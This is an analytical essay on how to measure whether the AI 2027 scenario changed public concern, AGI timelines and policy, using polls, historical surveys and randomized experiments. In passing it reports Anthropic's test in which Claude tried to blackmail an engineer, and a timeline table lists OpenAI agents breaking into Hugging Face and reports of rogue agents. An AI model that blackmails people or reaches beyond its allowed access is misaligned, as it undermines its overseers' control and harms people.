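By December 2026, the Metaculus question page listed the AI Futures Project's November update among its "key factors" and labelled it as hastening AGI. After the update, Metaculus displayed 29 April 2030 and 15 April 2030 at different times, compared with 8 November 2030 on an earlier list of questions. The update did not necessarily cause this difference of about seven months, because METR's report had come out five days before the update and was the main reason for it. Metaculus users could have responded to METR's report directly, to the AI Futures Project's interpretation of it, or to other news since the earlier reading.

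*AI 2027* could have been more influential on Metaculus than its readership there would suggest. If it persuaded a few respected forecasters in April 2025, others may have followed them without reading it. Those followers would not mention the scenario when asked for their reasons, and a comparison of readers with non-readers would understate its effect because some non-readers would have changed their forecasts too.

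## Surveys before and after publication

Few people publish forecasts about AGI, so the only way to find out whether *AI 2027* changed ordinary people's minds is to ask them. Researchers can put the same question to a new sample each time (a repeated poll) or return to the same people (a panel study). Occasionally, a survey is already under way when an event happens, so researchers can compare people who answered before it with those who answered after.

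Repeated polls are common, but they show only the net change. If 37% of adults are worried in March and 43% in June, perhaps 6% became worried and nobody stopped, or 16% became worried and 10% stopped. A panel study, which surveys the same people each time, can tell these cases apart, and it avoids composition effects if few people drop out. In June, researchers can also ask who has read the scenario, then look up what those readers thought in March. But questioning people about AI in March may make them pay more attention to AI news in April.

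Polling organisations also use "panel" for the standing pool of people from which they draw their samples. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 members of its American Trends Panel about AI. Their answers show opinion at only one point in time unless someone compares them with the same members' earlier answers to the same questions.

### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

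The most useful repeated question comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans whether they are very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned that AI could bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov asked it four weeks before *AI 2027* came out (YouGov, 2025) and again twelve weeks afterwards.

| Dates | People surveyed | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
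|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| 5 to 7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The 2023 figures come from YouGov in April (YouGov, 2023) and November. MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site, reported the 2024 total, and YouGov (2026) published the latest figures.

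Concern rose by 6 points between March and June 2025. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference is about 5.7 points (4 × √2). The rise is only just larger than chance would usually produce. It also brought concern back to its level in November 2023, long before the scenario existed.

Other worries about AI grew over the same months. The share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about people depending on technology rose from 45% to 50%. The share very concerned about human extinction rose only from 14% to 16%. *AI 2027* is about losing control of superintelligence, so if it had caused the change, worry about extinction would probably have grown more than worry about deepfakes. A general worsening of attitudes toward AI fits these figures better.

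This shift toward pessimism had started before April. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. A straight-line projection of the rise between December and March would have given about 47% for June without taking the scenario into account. Answers to the extinction question give more support to the idea that the scenario had an effect, because YouGov found that concern about extinction had barely changed between December and March.

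Any of several other events between the March and June polls could have worried people who had never heard of *AI 2027*. In May, Google released Veo 3, which makes realistic video with sound, and Anthropic published a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. The same month, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, and Congress was debating whether to stop states from regulating AI.

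The June poll also preceded 80,000 Hours' film about the scenario, released on 9 July. By the following spring the film had millions of views, but concern about extinction was only 2 points higher than in June. The share of Americans who thought AI already was, or was at least somewhat likely to become, more intelligent than people had fallen from 60% in March 2025 to 54%. This second question comes closer to measuring timeline beliefs, although it is only about whether AI will "eventually" overtake people. Americans seem to have become more worried about AI without becoming more convinced of its future power, which is not what one would expect if *AI 2027* had been persuading them.

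People's own experience of AI changed too. In a poll released two weeks after the scenario, 37% of American adults said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By March 2026, the figure was 51% (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

People who tell YouGov that they are concerned may also mean different things. As a commenter pointed out in the forum discussion of *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, someone may be concerned because she thinks extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible however unlikely it is. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, only 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war. Even people who think extinction is likely may not make AI a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*,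 reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but that only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

### Surveys already under way when an event happens

Many other things can change opinion between polls taken almost four months apart. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, describe a method with a much shorter gap. It compares people who happened to answer a survey before a surprising event with people who happened to answer the same survey after it.

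Muñoz and colleagues use the example of the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015, which happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in France. On a scale from 0 to 10, satisfaction with the government was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed after the attack. But those people were also younger, better educated and harder to reach, so they might have answered differently anyway. Muñoz and colleagues therefore kept only the interviews from the 20 days on either side of the attack, which cut the sample from 1,867 people to about 300. They then weighted the answers so that the two groups matched on characteristics such as age and education, and estimated that the attack raised satisfaction by 1.07 points.

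The method depends on two assumptions. The first, which Muñoz and colleagues call excludability, is that the date of an interview affects the answers only through the event. It fails if something else happens at the same time or if opinion was already drifting. The second, ignorability, is that whether someone answers before or after the event is unrelated to what she would have said without it. It fails if, for instance, retired people answer the phone in the first week of the survey and busy parents in the third.

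Researchers can partly test both assumptions. They can check whether the two groups have similar backgrounds, or split the earlier interviews in half and look for a change before the event. They can also look at answers that the event should not have affected, much as the deepfake question helps with YouGov's figures. But only 11 of the 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed looked for an earlier trend.

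Suppose a survey about AI had run from 27 March to 10 April 2025. The release of *AI 2027* on 3 April would have surprised nearly everyone, as the method requires. But President Trump had announced his tariffs the day before, and a jump in general anxiety could also have affected answers about AI. A more serious problem is that the method works best for events that almost everybody hears about. Almost everyone in France must have known about the Charlie Hebdo attack by the next day, 8 January 2015, whereas very few Americans answering a survey on 5 April 2025 would have heard of *AI 2027*. Comparing answers from before and after the release would have measured the average effect of the scenario's availability on a population that had mostly not seen it.

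### The smallest change a poll can detect

Every national survey dilutes a scenario's effect because it includes people who never encountered the scenario. If 2% of adults encounter a scenario and it makes an extra 5 in every 100 of them worried about AI, the national share who are worried rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If two polls each question *n* people, and opinion is fairly evenly divided, the smallest change that meets this standard is

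d = 2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With 1,000 people in each poll, *d* is about 6 percentage points. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many people, so detecting a change of 0.1 points would take about 3.9 million people in each poll.

Real polls are somewhat less precise than simple random samples, because pollsters give some people's answers extra weight to make the sample resemble the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a "design effect" of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults about AI, so the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. With that design effect, two polls of 1,000 people each could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more, and detecting a change of 0.1 points would take 6.6 million people per poll.

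Unchanged poll results are no evidence that a scenario failed to persuade its readers. Even if it convinced all of them, the national figure would rise by at most 2 points, and two ordinary polls, one before publication and one after, would probably not detect a change that small.

A large jump in concern is unlikely to come from readers alone. Suppose 2% of American adults had encountered *AI 2027* by June 2025, a high estimate given the website's early traffic. If 37% of them were already concerned about extinction, persuading all the rest would have raised the national figure by 1.3 points. At least 4.7 points of the 6-point rise would have to come from people who had not encountered the scenario in any form.

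Polls can detect a change that reaches nearly everyone. In Britain, the share of people who named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival*. By then ChatGPT had come out, and warnings from prominent AI researchers had made headlines.

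By the same formula, detecting a 5-point change among readers takes about 1,570 readers in each poll. If readers are 2% of the population, pollsters would have to question about 78,000 people per poll to find that many. A panel study could use fewer because it compares each reader's answers before and after publication, but it would have had to start before April 2025. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that even ordinary polls that allow comparisons over several years are rare on this subject.

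### An audience at Harvard

It is much easier to question people who are known to have heard the argument. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

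*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 gave answers that could be matched across the two surveys.

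The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next. If five people answer 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70, and one of them moves from 50 to 70, the median rises from 50 to 70 but the average rises by only 4 points. At Harvard the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

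People who said they had known less about the subject raised their estimates more. Among the 15 who had previously heard "a little" about the argument, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 3 points among those who had heard "a great deal". Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though ten people are too few to show much. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when hearing several new arguments may have led some people to rate their earlier knowledge lower.

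The audience was far from typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to a similar question was 16.2%, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the Harvard group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. This makes the study a poor guide to the general public. It matters less for studying the readers of *AI 2027*, who also chose to spend time on the subject.

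The study had no control group, but outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds in about an hour. A greater concern is that the survey itself influenced the answers, because people who answer the same question twice in an evening may think harder the second time or feel that they ought to have learned something. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymity reduces but does not remove. Surveying a second audience before and after an unrelated talk would have shown how much this mattered. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who answered both, the results overstate the event's effect.

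Nobody surveyed the audience again a week or a month later, so the change may have faded within days. The survey questions were also about risk, not when AGI would arrive. Someone can raise their estimate of the risk from 50% to 70% and still expect AGI in 2045.

### The surveys around *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. About 100 million people watched it, including more than half of American adults (Overpeck, 2012, *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*). With an audience that large, a national poll dilutes the effect on viewers much less. A 5-point effect on half the adult population would move the national figure by 2.5 points, which two polls of about 6,300 people each could reliably detect.

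Both sides of the nuclear debate expected a strong reaction to the film. Nuclear freeze campaigners organised viewing parties, while conservatives predicted hysteria. Hopkins (1983) warned in a White House memo of 3 November that the film "could have a significant effect on public opinion".

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. They found that the film did not transform views of nuclear war or weapons, and that no new movement against nuclear weapons followed. The only surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan. The film may not have been the only reason, because immediately afterwards ABC interviewed his secretary of state, who presented it as an argument for the government's existing policy. Support for a nuclear freeze also had little room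 to grow, since some polls had put it at about 80% the year before.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, came to a different conclusion after surveying the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and felt less able to help prevent one, yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed partly to the publicity surrounding it.

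Both studies could be right. Schofield and Pavelchak asked about feelings and intentions, which can change while opinions on weapons policy stay the same. Crossen and colleagues telephoned their first sample before the film aired but after weeks of controversy about it, so any effect of that controversy was present in both of their samples. Schofield and Pavelchak's surveys were further apart, so they captured more of the publicity, but other news could also have affected the answers. Three days after the broadcast, for example, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

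A still longer gap between surveys could have led to the wrong conclusion. In a master's thesis on nuclear fear in the 1980s, Powell notes that Americans' expectations of imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when *The Day After* appeared. Someone comparing polls from 1982 and 1984 might have concluded that the film reassured people.

The film's most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast. Craig (2023), in *'The Day After'*, argues that the events of that autumn, including watching the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Overpeck is more sceptical. He cites Reagan's later recollection that the film "left me greatly depressed", but sees no immediate effect on his foreign policy and points out that Reagan kept insisting on new missiles in Europe. National polls cannot settle a disagreement about one man.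 Reagan's recollection cannot settle it either, because that autumn the Soviet Union had also shot down a Korean airliner and come close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack, and either event might have changed his policy without the film.

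## Experiments on readers and legislators

Researchers can randomly assign who reads a text about AI, whereas they can't observe how the autumn of 1983 would have gone without *The Day After*. Such experiments have shown that a short text can get a legislator to click on a link or make members of the public somewhat more worried. The texts have had less effect on when people expect advanced AI to arrive or what they want governments to do about it.

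### What random assignment does

In the invented example, readers expected AGI in 2031 and non-readers expected it in 2041, and selection explained eight of those ten years. Random assignment removes the part of the gap caused by selection. Suppose that half of 400 people would say 2033 without reading the scenario and the other half would say 2041, and that reading it makes anyone's forecast two years earlier. If people are assigned to read it by coin flip, each group will have about 100 people of each kind. Readers then average 2035 and non-readers 2037, and the two-year gap is the effect of reading.

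Deciding by coin flip who reads a scenario removes selection bias, even when the researcher doesn't know how the people differ. Chance will leave some imbalance between the groups, but less as they get larger. Concurrent events don't bias the comparison either, because if a company releases a striking new model during the experiment, both groups hear about it. The event may still change how persuasive the scenario is, so the result applies to the time of the experiment.

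An experiment like this provides little evidence about people who read a scenario by choice. Paid participants finish texts they would otherwise have abandoned, and people who seek out a scenario may be easier to persuade or may already agree with it. Most researchers also question participants minutes after the reading, so they cannot tell whether an effect will last a week.

These experiments also don't usually measure how readers influence other people, which could be most of a scenario's effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research going back to the 1940s which found that voters took their views mainly from opinion leaders they knew personally. If that holds for AI, a scenario that convinces one respected person in an office may have more effect than one that slightly worries a thousand strangers.

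### Stories in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, ran an experiment on all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators. Working with a non-partisan think tank, they wrote six versions of an email invitation to a webinar about AI and sent each legislator one at random.

Some versions told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China, or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control version gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, who clicked to register for the webinar and who attended it.

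Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than those who received the control email, and expert information increased engagement by about as much. The 30% is a relative increase, and Schiff and Schiff give no base rates in their summary of the study for the London School of Economics. An increase from 5% to 6.5% would mean 15 more legislators responding per thousand, while an increase from 20% to 26% would mean 60 more.

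Clicking on a link is a sign of attention rather than agreement, since a legislator may open a story because she doubts it. An aide may also have done the clicking. The control email gave people less to click on, because it linked to a think tank's home page while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet. That could account for some of the 30%, but it doesn't affect the comparison between stories and expert information, in which stories had no clear advantage. Lifland's view that a story feels more pressing than an argument may still be right about *AI 2027*, but these emails give it little support.

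None of the stories was about AI escaping human control. The one about China comes closest to the plot of *AI 2027*, but legislators were just as interested in emails about social and ethical problems. Engagement was higher in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and much higher in legislatures with more staff and resources. These results are hard to extend to the US Congress in 2025, which had plenty of staff but had already heard a great deal about AI.

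### Arguments and headlines about AI risk

Whether a text about the dangers of AI changes what people believe is a separate question, and small studies of it can mislead. Two researchers who had collected arguments for AI risk on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group, tested them on about 570 Americans in four informal polls. They asked each person how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again.

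In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from about 24%. In an earlier poll that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. *AI 2027* reached many people through podcasts, articles and hostile reviews that supplied counterarguments, so its effect on them could have been smaller than its effect on people who read only the text, or even in the opposite direction.

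The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons showing ranges gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the danger. With only about 45 people per argument, the rankings are unreliable. But if people call an irrelevant argument compelling, asking readers whether a text impressed them is a poor way to find out whether it changed their minds.

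Wilson relied on this kind of question in a pilot study of 100 people, each of whom read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned. A story about humans gradually losing control to AI scored highest on average, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. Wilson concluded that the public is easy to influence on this subject. If the music argument is right, some of those readers would have reported more concern after reading almost anything.

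Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide much better evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

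In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI's threat to humanity raised people's ratings of its capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. They also later suspected that their capability question mixed up how likely people thought a disaster was with how bad it would be. Still, a few headlines probably make people take the danger a little more seriously. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about AI's present harms, which worried people more than the threat to humanity throughout.

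Longer texts may have larger effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave a "Doomsday" packet to 97 people who passed a reading test on it. The packet contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of Claude trying to blackmail an executive in a simulation. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had changed than if it hadn't. They also had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, even though the packet dealt with that directly.

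The finding about safety testing is weaker than it looks, because people answered different questions before and after reading. If the second set tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall anyway. Although Hou and colleagues assigned packets at random and had more than 700 other people read neutral explanations of AI, they judged the Doomsday packet only by comparing its readers' answers before and after, as Kestin and Soares did with their Harvard audience. Since Hou and colleagues have published their data, someone could now compare the changes among Doomsday readers with those among people who read a neutral explanation, such as the one about film recommendations.

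### Telling people when advanced AI will arrive

These studies are about danger, but many claims about *AI 2027* are about dates. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates on 2,440 American adults. They told three randomly chosen groups that experts expected "transformative AI", capable of replacing workers in many professions, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group received no date.

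Shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job losses, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three groups that received a date were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they did not want different policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people's own estimates of when automation would come also hardly changed.

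Only the group that read about 2060 became significantly more worried about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that the later date may have seemed more credible. If so, a scenario with 2027 in its title might be less persuasive. But the result is weak evidence for this, because an effect can be significant in one group and just miss significance in another without the groups really differing. The lack of an effect from shorter timelines is more informative, since four equal groups would have had about 610 people each, enough to detect quite small differences between them.

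The experiment casts doubt on the idea that scenarios influence millions of people who simply hear that some experts expect AGI in 2027 and adjust their own timelines accordingly. It doesn't show that reading *AI 2027* in full would leave people's timeline beliefs unchanged, because the vignettes only asserted a date, whereas a scenario tries to show how the world would get there.

### Making a distant risk feel close

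One reason to write a scenario is to make a distant danger feel real. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how real a danger felt separately from people's views on policy. In the study's system, a person answers questions about her life and then completes a story about an event that affects her. The system drafts the beginning and suggests short continuations while she writes the rest. The writing takes six or seven minutes.

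The first experiment had 1,007 participants and the second had 894. In the first, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to the grants that train such doctors. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day. Some participants, chosen at random, instead read an expert's story about the same general issue, and others used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

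The table gives the effect of co-writing a personal story in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.36 would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 64% of it.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
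| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy views much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the science funding experiment, policy views also shifted among people who knew little about the subject but hardly at all among the rest. The second experiment asked more detailed policy questions, which may explain part of the difference.

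If scenarios work the same way, *AI 2027* would have changed newcomers' policy views more than those of people with settled opinions about AI. The Harvard surveys and the emails to state legislators loosely fit this pattern, since people who had heard less of the argument changed their estimates more, and legislators in states without AI laws clicked more. But neither of the system's stories involved AI taking over, and the system wrote about each participant's own life, which a published scenario cannot do.

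Concrete detail also made some participants skeptical. Some said the 14-month wait made the problem vivid, while others said it was too long to believe. One found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". *AI 2027* runs a similar risk by dating its events by month and year.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short account of a harm such as deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Stories about one identifiable victim raised concern more than versions that described the same risk with statistics. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one about an invented future event. These results give some support to Lifland's preference for stories, but the advantage came from having a victim to picture, which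 dangers to the whole of humanity rarely offer.

Trippenbach and colleagues are more pessimistic about talk of extinction. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. They argue that *AI 2027* won media attention, but that this does not automatically lead to public action because people underestimate exponential growth and so find the story unrealistic. They did not test the scenario itself, and a ranking of messages cannot show whether any of them changes minds. The message ranked least compelling could still make people more worried, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did.

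### Has anyone tested a scenario?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027*. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which tested an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Field chose Aschenbrenner's essays for their vivid picture of the near future. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random: the Aschenbrenner excerpt, an older warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another by the computer scientist Bill Joy, or, as the control, a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI.

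People rated nine statements before and after reading. One was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed with it at the start. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's passage had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold coherent worldviews that are hard to shift.

The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. The formula for the smallest change that two polls can reliably detect also works for experiments. With *n* people in each group, and *d* measured in standard deviations, it becomes

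d = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

With 22 people in each group, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about *d* = 0.84, or roughly one point on the five-point scale that Field used. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower this somewhat. The study could easily have missed an effect of the passage as large as those in the satellite experiment. People who already cared about AI safety may also have been more willing to answer, and 24 of the 111 participants dropped out. If those who disliked a passage were more likely to drop out, the groups were no longer comparable.

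*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, reports on a still smaller experiment with 42 members of a chat group connected with the forum. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control China's military. Participants in this half had to decide whether to order a strike, and 38% did. They then rated four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next century as 5 to 9 percentage points more likely than the other participants did.

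The result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04), and the participants already thought a lot about AI. Still, it suggests that a frightening story about a race might make readers expect more cooperation, a possibility few people discuss when they credit scenarios with influence.

More results may come from *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026), a registered trial on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn. Fossett et al. are keeping the design secret until the trial is complete so that participants don't find out about it.

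### An experiment that would measure a scenario's effect

In a good test, researchers would first ask a large, varied group of people when they expect a clearly defined form of AGI and which policies they support. Some weeks later, when people had partly forgotten their answers, the researchers would randomly assign each person to read the full scenario, a plain summary of the same claims and dates, or a text on an unrelated subject.

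Comparing the full scenario with the unrelated text would show what effect reading it has, and comparing it with the summary would show whether the story adds anything to the claims. Because the scenario is more than 70 pages long and takes much longer to read than the summary, a fourth group could read a long technical report with the same forecasts, to help separate the effect of the story from that of reading time. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) describes a similar comparison, on another subject, of a video, two long texts and a short vignette. A video would be worth adding here too, since far more people seem to have watched the film about *AI 2027* than read the scenario to the end.

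Many people assigned to read a 70-page scenario would not finish it. Those who finish are likely to be more interested in AI, so comparing only them with the control group would reintroduce selection bias. The analysis should instead keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. If 40% finish, and the scenario moves their forecasts two years earlier without affecting anyone else's, the group's average forecast will move 0.8 years earlier. Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 gives the two-year effect on those who finished.

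This dilution means the experiment needs many more participants. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 390 people per group if everyone finished the text. If only 40% finished, the average effect would fall to 0.08, and they would need about 2,450 per group, or 7,350 for three groups. If 30% then dropped out before the last survey, they would have to recruit 10,500 at the start. Using people's earlier answers to reduce noise would lower these numbers.

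The researchers should ask everyone the same questions in the same format immediately after the reading and again, say, one month and six months later. A few answers like "the year 3000" can distort the average timeline. Comparing medians, or the share of people who expect AGI within ten years, would avoid this. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to hear and answer accordingly. They would have less reason to do so in a later survey that covers many subjects and appears to come from somebody else. Over six months, some of the control group will come across the scenario, which would make its effect look smaller, so the final survey should ask whether participants have seen it elsewhere.

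To learn about people who read by choice, the researchers could let another randomly chosen group pick its own text, then compare the earlier views of those who picked the scenario with everyone else's. Before assigning texts to the other participants, the researchers could also ask which one each person would pick, then check whether the scenario had a larger effect on people who wanted to read it.

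It is probably too late to run a good experiment on *AI 2027*. Millions of people have encountered it, and much of what seemed far-fetched in April 2025 has since been in the news. An experiment now would measure what the text adds to what people have already heard. Whoever writes the next scenario could run a better experiment by giving it to a random sample of people before publishing it.

To measure more than clicks, researchers could send a new scenario to a random half of the 7,300 state legislators and use public transcripts to count how often each half mentions AGI over the following year. With about 3,650 legislators in each group, even an effect of 0.07 standard deviations would probably be detectable. But legislators talk to their colleagues, so a scenario that spread through a chamber would raise mentions in both groups, and the difference between them would miss much of its influence.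 Sending the scenario to every legislator in 25 randomly chosen states would largely avoid this problem. However, the experiment would then compare only 25 states with 25 others, and it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more unless the researchers also used each state's record from earlier years.

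## Separating a publication from ChatGPT and other AI news

A researcher estimating the effect of *AI 2027* on politics has to rely on timing, because no one randomly assigned which legislatures received it. Many other events since late 2022 could have raised policy attention or changed timeline beliefs by themselves, which makes this difficult.

### The main rival causes

| Date | Event | What it could explain |
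|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | General interest in AI among the public and politicians |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Talk of slowing down |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on extinction | Talk of AI ending humanity |
| September to December 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 and announces o3, its first reasoning models | Shorter timelines in early 2025 |
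| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a cheap reasoning model | Talk of a race with China |
| **April 2025** | ***AI 2027* appears** | |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which disappoints many people | Longer timelines in late 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic withholds its Mythos model from the public | Alarm about hacking |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform | Alarm about loss of control |
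| Early September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and Reuters reports another incident with rogue agents | Alarm about loss of control |

Events before April 2025 could also explain the shift in attention, because legislatures respond slowly. A model released in December can lead to a hearing in May. Warnings about extinction had also been circulating for two years. The 2023 statement, quoted in The Progressive (2026), said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". In June 2024, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that a handful of lawmakers planned to press the issue after a bipartisan Senate report had largely avoided it.

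A researcher can't combine all these events into a single measure of "AI news", because they shift opinion in different directions. GPT-5 made AGI look further away to many people, while o3 had made it look closer. After DeepSeek's release, a senator might have talked about AGI more often but wanted American companies to build it faster.

Important news also doesn't always lead to action in Congress. Weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) complained that Congress had done little about it. In June the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to create a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Someone who measured only congressional action would have missed that order.

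### Projecting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series is a way to estimate the effect of an event by projecting the earlier trend past it and measuring how far the outcome departs from the projection. The usual equation is

Y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D_t + β₃(t − T)D_t + ε_t

Y_t is the outcome in month *t*, such as the number of times legislators mention AGI, and *T* is the first month after publication. D_t is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. β₀ and β₁ describe the earlier trend, β₂ is any immediate jump, and β₃ is any change in how fast the outcome grows each month. ε_t is the variation the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

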